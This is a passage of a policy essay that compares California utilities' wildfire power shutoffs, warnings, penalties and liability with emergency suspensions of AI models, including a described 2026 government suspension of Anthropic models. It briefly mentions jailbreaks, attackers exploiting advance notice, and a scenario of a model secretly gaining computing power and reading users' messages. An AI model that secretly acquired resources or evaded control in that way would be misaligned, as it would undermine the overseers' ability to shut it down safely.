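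Utilities must take extra steps to warn medical baseline customers. They must keep these customers' contact details current and let them choose a different way to hear about shutoffs from the one used for bills. They must also work out with local officials how to reach people who need electricity to stay alive, if necessary by knocking on the door. They then report how many attempts they made and how many customers they reached. PG&E (2026) also writes separate versions of its two main advance messages for medical baseline customers.

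### What went wrong in October 2019

PG&E's shutoffs that autumn were the first large test of an earlier version of these rules. CPUC's *Presiding Officer's Decision on Alleged Violations of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2021), by one of the commission's judges, examines what went wrong.

The most visible failure was PG&E's website, which was down or barely working for most of the shutoff of 9 to 12 October. The company had directed customers there in its warnings for maps, updates and an address lookup tool. PG&E had run simulations and split its servers between two data centres to prepare for heavy traffic, but it had never tested the servers that delivered the site's fixed content because they had not caused trouble before. The company blamed the outage on worldwide interest in the shutoff, then conceded that most of the visitors were its own customers.

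A smaller shutoff in September had already caused a jump in website traffic. The Mussey Grade Road Alliance, a party to the case, argued that PG&E should have expected people waiting to lose power to check the site repeatedly. PG&E fixed the site within days, and it kept working during the larger shutoffs later that month. The judge took this as evidence that the company could have prevented the failure. The commission now requires every utility to have enough capacity for the highest demand a shutoff could cause.

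PG&E's maps overstated the boundaries of the shutoff area by as much as 20% because the company had added a margin around it. PG&E said that the state's emergency office had asked for maps in this form, and that a note on its website called them "a general outline". Cities needed more exact maps. They spent time preparing buildings that were never going to lose power, and San José had to scramble to keep its emergency centres for residents running once it discovered the error.

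PG&E also ran private web portals where local governments could download details of the shutoff. San José found Bakersfield's data there, and Marin County received files for two other counties. PG&E argued that the portals had never gone down, but the judge replied that a portal with the wrong city's data was effectively inaccessible.

About 50,000 customers, a little under 3% of those who lost power, received no advance warning across the three October shutoffs. PG&E had no contact details for more than 20,000 of them. According to the consumer group TURN, PG&E knew in September that it lacked details for up to 5% of its customers and decided to visit only those on medical baseline.

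PG&E failed to warn other customers because it had tried to make the shutoffs smaller. It changed how it chose which lines to switch off, but had not tested its method for identifying the customers affected. Some homes were also temporarily connected to a line other than their usual one. Partial restrictions that spare most customers can therefore make it harder to tell who will be affected, and a utility that divides its lines more finely needs better records of who is on each section.

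About 1,100 of the unwarned customers were on medical baseline. San José had employees ready to knock on their doors, but PG&E insisted on sending the names through the county, and the city got them 30 minutes before the power went off. In 2021 the commission explicitly authorised utilities to give cities this information on request once they start preparing for a shutoff.

Phone support was one part of the system that worked. Calls to PG&E rose to as much as five times the normal volume, but the company had trained extra staff, and callers waited ten seconds or less on average.

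### The price of a missed warning

The judge set the penalty at $106 million, and the commission approved it on 23 September 2021, according to CPUC's *Disposition Letter for PG&E AL 6399-E*. The Associated Press (2020) reported that the commission's Public Advocates Office had asked for $165.7 million. PG&E had already given customers $86 million in bill credits, which counted towards the penalty, leaving about $20 million to pay. That was roughly 0.1% of the revenue the commission had authorised it to collect in 2019. Most of the $20 million went to customers as further credits, including $6.4 million for those on medical baseline.

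PG&E argued that no one had shown the missing warnings caused harm. The judge called the evidence of harm extensive, but much of it concerned spoiled food, hotel bills and lost business, which a warning would have reduced but not prevented. In Gorman and Callaway's survey, advance notice also made little difference to what households would pay to avoid an outage. That result is an average, though, and someone on home oxygen with a few hours of battery power can use a day's notice to find another battery or a place to stay.

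Penalties for later years were much smaller. In June 2022 the commission's staff proposed fining PG&E $12 million over its 2020 shutoffs, as CPUC announced. The company had warned customers widely beforehand, but staff found that it had sent them nothing when the power went off. PG&E contested the fine and settled for $8 million, according to CPUC's *Resolution SED-12* (2024). That resolution and CPUC's *Resolution M-4877* (2025) contain enough figures to work out a rough price for each missed warning:

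| Utility and year | Missed warnings | Penalty | Penalty per missed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E, 2019 | About 50,000 customers | $106 million | $2,120 |
| Edison, 2020 | 25,573 customers | $7 million | $274 |
| PG&E, 2021 | 146,110 notices | $1.75 million | $12 |
| PG&E, 2022 and 2023 | 4,272 notices | $57,220 | $13 |

The rows aren't fully comparable. The 2019 penalty also covered the website, the maps and the portals, and the last two rows count notices rather than customers, so one customer might be counted several times. Most of the notices missed in 2021 were due when the power went off or came back, when it was too late to prepare. Staff found no evidence that anyone was harmed that year. Still, $12 is probably less than it costs to send someone to a customer's door, so a penalty at that level gives a utility little financial reason to make the visit.

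### When the warning says not to worry

A false reassurance can be worse than silence. On 16 December 2025, an email from Xcel said that the Jamestown café in Colorado was not expected to lose power. The owner restocked because of the email, and the power went out the next day.

Boulder Reporting Lab, which reported the email, attributed the outage to the shutoff, but Xcel blamed storm damage, according to The Colorado Sun. If Xcel is right, the email was accurate about the shutoff but didn't help a café owner who needed to know whether the fridges would stay on. Wind dangerous enough for Xcel to cut power to other towns was also reason to expect damage in Jamestown. Xcel could have written that it had no plans to switch off the café's line but that the wind might bring it down.

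An AI provider could make a similar mistake. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it told customers that the order would not affect its other models. The order did not apply to those models, but when a provider switches off a popular model, people who used it move to the remaining ones, which may then slow down or reject requests.

### The last four hours of Fable 5

In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the software developer Willison (2026) recorded losing access as a customer, more than four hours after the government's order reached Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Fable 5 was still working for Willison at 9:01 p.m. Eastern Time, by which time Anthropic had published its statement. Willison then ran a small program that sent the model the word "hi" about once a minute. The model answered the 36th message with a greeting, but the 37th, at 9:59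 p.m., returned an error message that said Fable 5 was not available, recommended Opus 4.8 and linked to an explanation.

Customers who saw the statement by 9:01 p.m. had about an hour to save their work and switch models. California utilities aim to give their last advance warning one to four hours before a shutoff, so an hour was about the minimum by that standard. Anthropic could hardly have waited much longer, because the order took effect immediately.

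The error message answered most of California's five questions. It came from Anthropic, named the affected model and told the customer what to do. It linked to a statement of what Anthropic knew about the danger, which wasn't much, since the government had given the company no details in writing. Neither the message nor the statement said how long the suspension would last.

The message was less useful to software. It used the standard "not found" error code, which a program also gets when it requests something that doesn't exist, such as a misspelled model name. A program that checked only the code couldn't have distinguished that mistake from a national security order. With a separate code for suspensions, customers' software could have stopped retrying, alerted someone or switched to another model.

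### Customers the provider can't see

A utility's records list whoever pays the bill, who may be a landlord living elsewhere. The commission acknowledges that a utility can't reach tenants through such an account, and requires it to find other ways to reach everyone in the area. PG&E lets anyone sign up for alerts about an address, even without an account, according to PG&E's *Your guide to public safety power shutoffs*.

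Providers have the same problem with resellers. Many developers reach models through a gateway such as Vercel's, which passes their requests on to several providers. When a provider suspends a model, it can tell the gateway's operator, but only the operator can tell the developers, and only the developers can tell the people using their products. A nurse whose note-taking tool stops working may not know that it relied on a model.

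Each link in that chain adds delay, as San José found when PG&E sent it a list of names through the county. A delay of a few hours at each link might not matter with two days' notice, but with one hour's notice, most end users would hear after the service had stopped.

A provider could borrow PG&E's solution and publish a feed for each model that anyone can follow, including people who have no contract with the provider. The feed would help only if people knew which model their tools used, so the makers of products for hospitals and other critical work would have to tell them. Providers could also require resellers to forward suspension notices automatically. PG&E's experience suggests running a practice suspension first, because untested parts of its system failed during a shutoff.

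### What contracts and laws promise

Providers give much more notice when they retire a model, because there is no urgent danger. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before it removed GPT-4o for good in February 2026.

Customers can count on very little warning in an emergency. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms let it suspend a service if it believed there was a risk to the service or if the law prohibited it from continuing. Anthropic promised only "reasonable efforts" to notify customers in writing. Providers do need to be able to act at once, but a contract could allow that and still require them to tell customers within, say, an hour of the suspension, by a method the customers had chosen.

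European law gives some users a right to notice or reasons, but legislators didn't write the rules with the shutdown of a whole model in mind. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires a company that hosts users' content to give reasons when it suspends someone's account for illegal content or for breaking its rules. A provider that shuts down a model for everyone isn't accusing any user of either.

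The EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms comes closer. A platform that suspends a business must give its reasons by the time the suspension starts, and must usually give 30 days' notice before dropping the business altogether. But the regulation protects businesses that sell to consumers through a marketplace or app store, so it wouldn't normally cover a company that buys access to a model. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation. A 2019 directive on digital content also gives consumers a right to reasonable notice of changes that make a digital service clearly worse. That right is better suited to the retirement of a model than to an emergency.

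The United States has no general federal law requiring a technology company to warn customers before it suspends a service. California's law on the most advanced AI models, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Utilities must coordinate with the same office before a power shutoff and, unlike AI developers under this law, must also notify their customers.

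### When attackers read the warning

Suppose a provider announces at noon that it will suspend a model at 6 p.m. because of a jailbreak. Anyone who already knows the jailbreak learns that they have six hours left to use it, and others learn that the model has a serious flaw they could look for in that time.

In the invented example used earlier, a ten-day suspension would avoid $1.2 billion of expected harm, or $30 million for every six hours. If the provider leaves the service on for six hours to give notice, it gives up $30 million of that benefit. If the notice saves each of the 20 million users $2, because they can finish a task or set up another model, it is worth $40 million and the delay is justified.

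But that assumes attackers don't react to the announcement. If it makes an attack ten times as likely during those six hours, the delay costs $300 million and giving notice is a bad mistake. In this example, notice stops being worthwhile once the announcement raises the risk by more than a third. Nobody has measured how strongly attackers react to such announcements, so a provider facing a misuse risk this large should usually switch off the service first and explain immediately afterwards.

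The argument against advance notice applies only when the danger comes from someone who can read the announcement and act on it. If a medical chatbot has started recommending the wrong doses, there is no attacker to exploit a warning. The provider should tell users at once, even before it can switch the service off, so that they can ignore the answers. Advance notice is risky again when a model itself seems to be misbehaving and can read its users' messages or the news, as might happen in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario of a model secretly gaining computing power.

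A provider could also warn a few customers privately, such as hospitals and power companies, and switch everyone else off without notice. If each organisation it warns has an independent 1% chance of leaking the news, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 organisations and over 99% with 500. The list therefore has to be short, and the provider has to draw it up before the emergency. For everyone else who depends on the service, keeping a limited version running would be safer than warning them in advance.

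California utilities also keep some shutoff information from the public, even though the threat is weather rather than an attacker who could exploit it. They share detailed data with emergency services through secure portals, and they can keep lists of critical facilities confidential.

### The fact, the reason and the duration

A provider doesn't have to announce everything at the same time. Users need to know that the service has stopped, why it stopped and when it will return, and each of these carries a different risk:

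| | At once | Later | Who should hear first |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the service is stopping | Tell everyone at the moment of the shutdown | | A short list of customers whose work protects lives |
| Why | The general type of problem, and anything users must do about it | Technical details, after a fix | Other providers whose models may have the same flaw |
| For how long | The time of the next update | An estimate, once a fix is in sight | Dependent users |

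Once the service is off, attackers can see that for themselves, so announcing the shutdown to users gives them almost no new information. If the provider says nothing, customers may waste hours looking for a fault in their own software.

It is harder to decide how much to tell users about the reason for a suspension. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and publish the details after it is repaired. The same practice makes sense for a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards. Most customers don't need to do anything about a jailbreak, so "a security flaw" is enough explanation for the first day. But users need to know immediately about anything that changes what they should do. If a model has been writing insecure code for a week, for example, customers have to check that week's code now.

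Anthropic went further in June and described the technique to the public on the evening of the shutdown. This was probably safe, since Fable 5 was going offline and Anthropic believed other models could find the same software flaws without any trick. The description also helped Anthropic's side of the dispute by making the problem sound minor. A provider that wanted to justify a suspension would instead be tempted to exaggerate the problem.

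Duration is the hardest part of a warning for an AI provider to estimate, though it is the easiest for a utility. A utility knows roughly when the wind will drop and how long its crews take to inspect a line. A provider may not know whether a repair will take two days or two months, and a confident guess could mislead customers as badly as Xcel's email did. The provider can still follow California's rule and say when the next message will come. With a fixed daily update during the 19 days that Fable 5 was off, customers would have known they hadn't missed anything, even when there was no news.

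### Warnings that people learn to ignore

To leave fewer people unwarned, a utility has to warn more people who will end up keeping their power. In July 2026, an unusual weather pattern developed so late that PG&E missed the 48-hour deadline for notifying emergency services and began sending its warnings the day before the shutoff. It warned 7,790 customers and cut off 5,186. Of those who lost power, 16 had received no warning, about 0.3%, compared with nearly 3% in 2019. But 2,618 customers, a third of those warned, kept their power.

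That seems a good trade. Suppose a business would lose $1,000 in a shutoff it hadn't prepared for, and can avoid the whole loss by spending $100 on preparations. Preparing saves it money on average if more than one warning in ten is followed by a shutoff. In July, about two in three were.

A provider could easily suspend its service after fewer than one in ten warnings. In the earlier example of a test for severe jailbreaks, only 9% of positive results were correct. If the provider warned customers after every positive result but suspended the service only for truly severe flaws, this business would do better to ignore the warnings. Customers who ignored them would be acting sensibly, and louder or more frequent warnings wouldn't change their minds.

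California deals with this by separating possible shutoffs from likely ones. Utilities can publish a rolling seven-day forecast for anyone who wants to check it, and send direct messages only when a shutoff is a day or two away. Even so, a customer can receive six notices for a single shutoff, some in the middle of the night. PG&E missed many of its notices in 2021 because it didn't want to disturb people at night, but the commission's staff still counted the missed notices as violations. A customer who relies on a medical device would probably be more willing to be woken at 3 a.m. than one whose main concern is a full freezer.

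AI providers can give early warnings more easily than utilities can, because software can do much of the preparation for a suspension. A customer's system could receive every early warning, check that its substitute model still works and save unfinished tasks more often, without waking anyone. It would alert a person only if the suspension became certain or the substitute failed its check.

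## Who decides, and who answers for the damage

Customers lose something when a service stops, even if they are warned well. Any shutoff arrangement needs someone with the authority to impose that loss, someone to review the decision afterwards, and someone to pay. In California, the utility decides, the commission reviews the decision, and customers bear most of the loss themselves.

### The decision and the review

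The commission left the decision to utilities because only they know their lines well enough to judge, hour by hour, whether the lines will withstand the weather. The utility must then explain the shutoff in a report within ten business days, and the commission can review whether it was reasonable. According to Liu, the commission considers whether the utility had alternatives, whether it reasonably believed there was an imminent and significant risk, and what it did to reduce the harm of the outage. If the utility falls short on these points, the commission can fine it or limit what it may recover through its rates.

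The commission reviews shutoffs slowly. Its two main rulings on the autumn 2019 shutoffs came in June and September 2021. The review is also narrow, because it concentrates on conditions at the moment the utility cut the power. If two utilities face the same windstorms and only one has replaced its old poles, the other will have to cut power more often, and each time it can truthfully report that its lines weren't safe. The commission supervises maintenance separately, through yearly wildfire plans, but when it reviews a shutoff, it doesn't consider whether better maintenance ten years earlier would have made the shutoff unnecessary.

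Foehringer Merchant (2026) found in *Power outages to avoid wildfires are increasing* that utilities in at least 18 states have procedures for preventive shutoffs, but few states require utilities to report the shutoffs. In states without that requirement, regulators have to piece together what happened from news stories, public comments and utility filings.

### Gantner v. PG&E

Anthony Gantner sued PG&E in 2019 on behalf of customers who had lost power that autumn. The claim had four steps:

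1. PG&E had neglected its lines for decades.
2. The neglect made the lines unsafe in high winds.
3. PG&E therefore had to shut off the power.
4. The shutoffs cost customers $2.5 billion in spoiled food, lost business, lost phone service and other harm.

Gantner's complaint was about how PG&E's lines got into the state that led to the shutoffs. Given that state, cutting the power may well have been right, and Gantner did not claim that the shutoffs were unnecessary or that PG&E had broken the commission's rules in carrying them out.

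One California law lets people sue a utility that has broken the law, but another, section 1759 of the Public Utilities Code, stops most courts from interfering with the commission's work. To decide whether section 1759 blocks a lawsuit, courts ask whether the commission had authority over the subject, whether it used that authority, and whether the lawsuit would interfere with it. Both sides agreed on the first two points, so the case depended on whether the lawsuit would interfere.

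In November 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the suit would interfere with the commission's work. Liu, who wrote the opinion, gave three main reasons. First, the commission wants utilities to weigh the danger of a fire against the danger of losing power, and a company facing billions of dollars in damages might also weigh its own liability. Second, a jury would have to decide whether PG&E could have avoided the shutoffs, which would duplicate the commission's review and might contradict it. For example, Gantner pointed out that gusts during one shutoff never came close to 92 miles per hour, but the commission had declined to treat any wind speed as decisive. Third, the threat of damages might push PG&E to repair its grid faster than the commission had allowed for when it set customers' rates.

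Liu relied partly on a 2002 ruling in which the court held that customers couldn't sue over drinking water that met official contamination limits, but could sue over water that exceeded them. By analogy, customers couldn't sue over a shutoff that followed the rules. Liu acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect, because the commission had considered the water harmless but accepts that shutoffs hurt people. Liu answered that the commission had weighed that harm and decided that preventing fires could outweigh it.

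Gantner objected that utilities would get a "free pass" for their own negligence. Liu replied that customers could file a complaint with the commission, ask it to stop an improper shutoff, or comment on a utility's plans. Customers can't recover the cost of spoiled food in any of these ways, because the commission cannot award damages. Liu conceded that some customers might get nothing and told them to take the matter to the Legislature.

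The ruling left open whether a customer could sue a utility that acted negligently and broke the commission's rules when it decided on or carried out a shutoff. If so, a medical baseline customer whom PG&E failed to warn in 2019 might have had a better case than Gantner. The court declined to decide whether someone could bring a narrower suit over maintenance, and it did not rule on PG&E's own service terms, which the company said protect it whenever, in its "sole opinion", public safety requires cutting the power.

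### Whether utilities cut power too often

If a power line starts a fire, California courts can make the utility pay for the damage even if it wasn't careless. PG&E's wildfire claims came to $30 billion. That is about 250 times what the 2019 shutoffs cost the company, which was about $14 million in lost revenue plus the $106 million penalty.

The rule for weighing a suspension shows how this could distort a company's decision. Society gains from a shutoff when *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*. But suppose the company pays only a share *f* of the fire damage and a share *c* of customers' losses from the shutoff. A company that looked only at its own costs would cut the power when:

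*p* × *e* × *f* × *L* > *c* × *C*

Its break-even probability is therefore *c*/*f* times the right one. If it paid the same share of both losses, its interest would match the public's.

Suppose a one-day shutoff would cost customers $250 million and would certainly prevent any fire, and that a fire would do $5 billion of damage. The shutoff is worthwhile if the chance of a fire without it is above 5%. PG&E's lost revenue and penalty came to about 12% of the $1 billion that Catherine Wolfram estimated customers lost that October. A utility that paid 12% of the shutoff losses and all the fire damage would gain from cutting the power whenever the chance of a fire was above 0.6%. Without the penalty, which PG&E could have largely avoided by warning people properly, the threshold would be 0.07%.

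The evidence that utilities behave this way is mixed. DeAngelis thought 2019 may have had more shutoffs than necessary, and Horing and colleagues estimated that the expected costs of that season's shutoffs slightly exceeded their benefits. But the same incentive existed before 2018, when PG&E rarely used shutoffs. In Colorado, Xcel left the power on during the December 2021 windstorm that spread the Marshall Fire, and didn't use widespread shutoffs until 2024. Edison left its transmission lines on above Altadena. A shutoff also angers many people at once, while people usually don't notice a small risk of fire. After Xcel's first shutoff, in April 2024, Colorado's governor wrote to the company to complain.

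The financial incentive is real, but companies seem to have acted on it mainly after they learned from a disastrous fire how much they could lose. California has since weakened that incentive with a 2019 law that created a $21 billion fund to help pay wildfire claims and, in most cases, capped what a careless utility has to repay.

Gantner's case exposes a second problem, that a utility can save money by shutting off power instead of maintaining its lines when shutoffs cost it almost nothing. The formula doesn't account for this because it takes the condition of the lines as given. Requiring payments to customers for each shutoff would give utilities a reason to do the maintenance. The payment could be a fixed amount per household, like the one the Boulder Chamber proposed, so that no jury would have to judge the decision to shut off power. But if the payment were too high, utilities might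 leave the power on in dangerous weather.

### Colorado's unfinished rules

Colorado has no ruling like Gantner, but its customers also have little chance of recovering their losses. They generally have to prove gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or wilful misconduct, according to the Denver Gazette's *Xcel customers face steep hurdles in suing over spoiled goods*. Jack Luellen, a lawyer quoted in the article, thinks a claim could proceed if Xcel knowingly ignored severe defects, such as cracked poles, that directly made the shutoff necessary.

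That is an extreme version of the claim that failed in California. It would be hard to prove, because the inspection records showing what Xcel knew might come out only after a lawsuit began. If customers won, Xcel's shareholders would pay, since the state's rules don't let a utility recover the cost of negligence suits through its rates.

After the December 2025 shutoffs, Colorado's Public Utilities Commission began work on permanent rules, holding a public hearing in January 2026 and running a survey. Its *Public Utilities Commission (PUC) Newsletter* gave a timetable, with a formal proposal in the spring and final rules by the end of the year. According to Cedar News' *Proposed power shutoff rules draw debate over wildfire mitigation* (2026), utilities, local governments, consumer advocates and residents were still arguing over the proposal on 23 November, divided on whether it is better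 to cut power unnecessarily or to risk leaving lines on in extreme fire weather. "This is not exact science," said Robert Garvey, the administrative law judge at the hearing.

*Utility Wildfire Mitigation Plans* (2025), a draft bill from the Colorado General Assembly, proposed limiting what a utility owes for fire damage if the state has approved its wildfire plan. That would lower *f* in the formula above. A utility would have less reason to cut power too readily, but also less reason to maintain its lines beyond what the plan required.

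### The legal basis of the June order

When the US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, nobody had written rules for such a decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments first. It had used such letters before, for example to block sales of advanced chips to China.

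Lutnick gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One is a law that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis. But that rule concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's order covered foreigners from every country, including close allies.

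A more basic question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer sends a request and receives an answer, but the model stays on the provider's computers. The department had written in three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to some remote use, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover that use.

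Lawyers have suggested two ways around this problem. One, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers, relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce the model's abilities, giving someone access might amount to handing over the technology. The essay replies that the department treats ordinary software differently. An expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from a finished program, but the rules still don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

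The other argument is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the rules cover information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, which could include tools for cyberattacks. An answer containing a working attack might qualify. This argument is more promising because such an answer does reach the user. But it supports controls on dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. To justify that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

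Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible, while the Harvard essay called it novel and uncertain. The most natural use of the law would be to control copies of the model itself. Customers never receive a copy, so this would hardly affect them, but it would affect Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warned that it could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5.

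Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded its legal powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with no order to block. The case would have been difficult anyway, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautions that courts also tend to defer to the government on national security.

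Legion asked the court to cancel the order, so winning would not have compensated anyone for the lost work. Federal law also largely protects the government from paying damages for decisions that involve policy judgment, and Anthropic's contracts let it suspend a service when the law requires it. Anthropic's customers therefore bore their own losses, as most PG&E customers did. Unlike PG&E's customers, they had no report to read and no regulator to review the decision.

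### What other laws allow

The European Union has a more explicit power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first and can make the provider's promises binding. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the provider can challenge the fine in court. Under the Act's timetable, these powers began on 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned.

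| Source of power | Who can act | What they can do to a model already in use |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Require a licence at once, by private letter |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a refusal |
| EU privacy law | National data protection authorities | Ban the processing of personal data, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023 |
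| California's law on advanced models | State attorney general | Seek penalties for breaches such as unreported incidents, but not order a suspension |
| Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms | Anthropic | Suspend the service if it believes there is a risk |

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down fully and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The law the state passed in 2025 relies instead on published safety plans and incident reports. A state can still ask a court to stop a harmful business practice under its general consumer-protection law, but it would have to persuade a judge first.

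The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed before the June dispute, would give the Commerce Department firmer authority over remote use. That authority alone would not give customers a hearing or a public explanation.

### A process for suspending a model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a government power to stop dangerous models a few days before Lutnick used such a power. Rozenshtein quotes the essay in which Amodei argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". When Anthropic objected to the order, it repeated that such a power should be set out in statute.

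Amodei stated his conditions before the order, and the order clearly failed to meet some of them. The government published no independent assessment and no standard that other companies could check themselves against. This weakens the criticism that the company supports regulation only until a regulator acts.

Critics with very different views of regulation both objected to how little process the government had followed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that a licensing system might be necessary, but called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing or agreed threshold. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objected to any required approval. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which companies could work with the government before releasing a model. The institute's *The Fable Fiasco*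 argued that ten days later the government imposed the compulsory approval it had disclaimed, with "even less process than the voluntary framework".

Anthropic had cooperated with the government before the release and still had to withdraw its model. *License to Model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, therefore asks how voluntary such pre-release reviews are. On 26 June, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. The developer called the limited release a short-term step. A company that has seen a competitor's product switched off can hardly treat such a request as optional.

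The best argument for the order, which Loveless sets out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is about timing. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. Amodei's third-party assessment could take weeks, and someone might exploit a serious flaw before it was finished.

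The need to act quickly at the start doesn't explain the lack of process afterwards. In urgent cases, a US federal judge can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge finds good reason to extend it. The judge also usually requires whoever asked for the order to put up money to cover the other side's losses if it proves wrong, though the federal government is exempt.

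A law on AI suspensions could work similarly. Officials could order a suspension immediately, but would have to give the company their evidence within a day or two and publish as much of it as safety allowed. An independent panel with technical staff would then test the evidence, and the suspension would end after two weeks unless the panel renewed it. Anthropic's models were off for more than two weeks. Some evidence would have to stay secret, so the panel's members would need security clearances. This procedure would at least produce a record checked by someone outside the dispute, though the decision could still be wrong.

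### Why a provider might wait too long

Unlike a utility, an AI company usually has a stronger incentive to keep its service running than to suspend it. If it suspends a model, its customers can move to a competitor the same afternoon, and some won't come back, whereas PG&E's customers can't switch to another electricity network when it cuts the power. And if the company leaves the model running and criminals use it to attack a bank, the bank may struggle to make the company pay.

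In the earlier invented example, $200 billion is at stake, and a suspension that would prevent 60% of the expected harm is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.5%. If the provider would lose $200 million in sales and expected to pay for 5% of any harm, it would gain from suspending the service only if the probability were above 3.3%, nearly seven times as high. If it expected to pay for half the harm, that threshold would fall to 0.33%, and it would suspend the service too readily because it ignores what its users lose.

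Companies also care about their reputations, and their staff may care about preventing harm. OpenAI accepted losses when it paused training in August 2026 and held back a model in September, though neither step interrupted a public service. In June Anthropic wanted to keep Fable 5 on, which is consistent with the incentive, but it also had evidence that the flaw was minor, and one case isn't enough to tell whether the incentive or the evidence explains its position.

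Two lawsuits from autumn 2026 could change these incentives. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The agents were running in an internal test, so the case isn't about failing to suspend a public service. But the same reasoning could apply to a provider that kept a service on after learning of a serious flaw that someone then exploited. A win for the state would give providers more reason to suspend early. It could also discourage them from recording their risk estimates, which might later help prove that they had foreseen the risk.

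The other case concerns companies acting together. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

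The suit is about slowing development, but a joint suspension could raise the same issue more sharply. Suspending only one of two models with the same flaw may achieve little, because attackers can switch to the other. But an agreement between competitors to withdraw both would reduce customers' choices in the way antitrust law is meant to prevent. The companies would face less legal risk if one told the other about the flaw and each then made its own decision. They might not both suspend, though, because each would still fear losing customers by going first. A government order covering both would solve that problem, which is one reason to give a public authority this power.

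Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could say, for instance, that companies may share details of a flaw and the date by which each expects to fix it, but not prices or plans for future products.

### Protecting suspensions from lawsuits

Some providers might still hesitate to suspend a service because they fear claims from the people who lose it. A law could protect providers from damages if they acted in good faith, meaning they honestly believed the danger was serious.

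The main argument for protection is that courts would judge these decisions in hindsight, when even well-judged suspensions will usually look like false alarms. The users who lost money are easy to identify, but nobody can name the people an attack would have hurt if the service had stayed on. Staff with an hour to decide might leave a dangerous model on for fear of a lawsuit. Liu argued similarly in Gantner that the prospect of damages could distort a decision meant to be about public safety.

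But the court barred customers from suing because a regulator, the commission, had rules for shutoffs, reviewed shutoffs afterwards and could punish a utility that broke the rules. AI providers in the United States have no equivalent regulator, so protecting them in the same way would leave neither the courts nor a regulator to hold them accountable for a suspension.

Good faith is also an easy test to pass. A provider could withdraw a model that was losing money and call it a safety measure, or honestly believe in a danger after a careless investigation. It could also suspend every user in good faith because it had never built the tools to suspend only a few, just as a sensible PG&E shutoff could be necessary because the company had failed to maintain its lines. Full protection from liability would excuse the poor preparation as well as the decision.

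Providers may need less protection from liability than it seems, since contracts such as Anthropic's already allow the company to suspend service when it sees a risk. Protection would matter more against claims from people who have no contract with the provider, such as a patient whose hospital lost a tool it relied on, but these people are also the least able to protect themselves.

A narrower law could protect the decision to suspend but not earlier negligence. To qualify, a provider would have to record its reasons at the time, explain why a partial restriction would not have been enough, and publish a report within ten business days, as California's utilities must. It would remain liable if it had ignored a known flaw for months or had promised a hospital a fallback that didn't exist. Colorado's gross negligence standard could mark where protection ends, though it may be too generous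 when only the company holds the records of what it knew.

A provider protected from lawsuits could still pay business customers a fixed amount for each day of a suspension, whether or not it was at fault. The amount should be well below their full losses, since the provider already loses revenue and a large bill would give it another reason to delay a suspension. When a government orders the suspension, the payment could come from public funds, which would give officials a reason to consider the losses a false alarm would cause.

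## Restoring service and keeping a fallback

Each day of a suspension adds to customers' losses, so whoever stopped the service needs a way to tell when it is safe to restart it. California's utilities have a routine for this and a time limit, but AI providers have neither.

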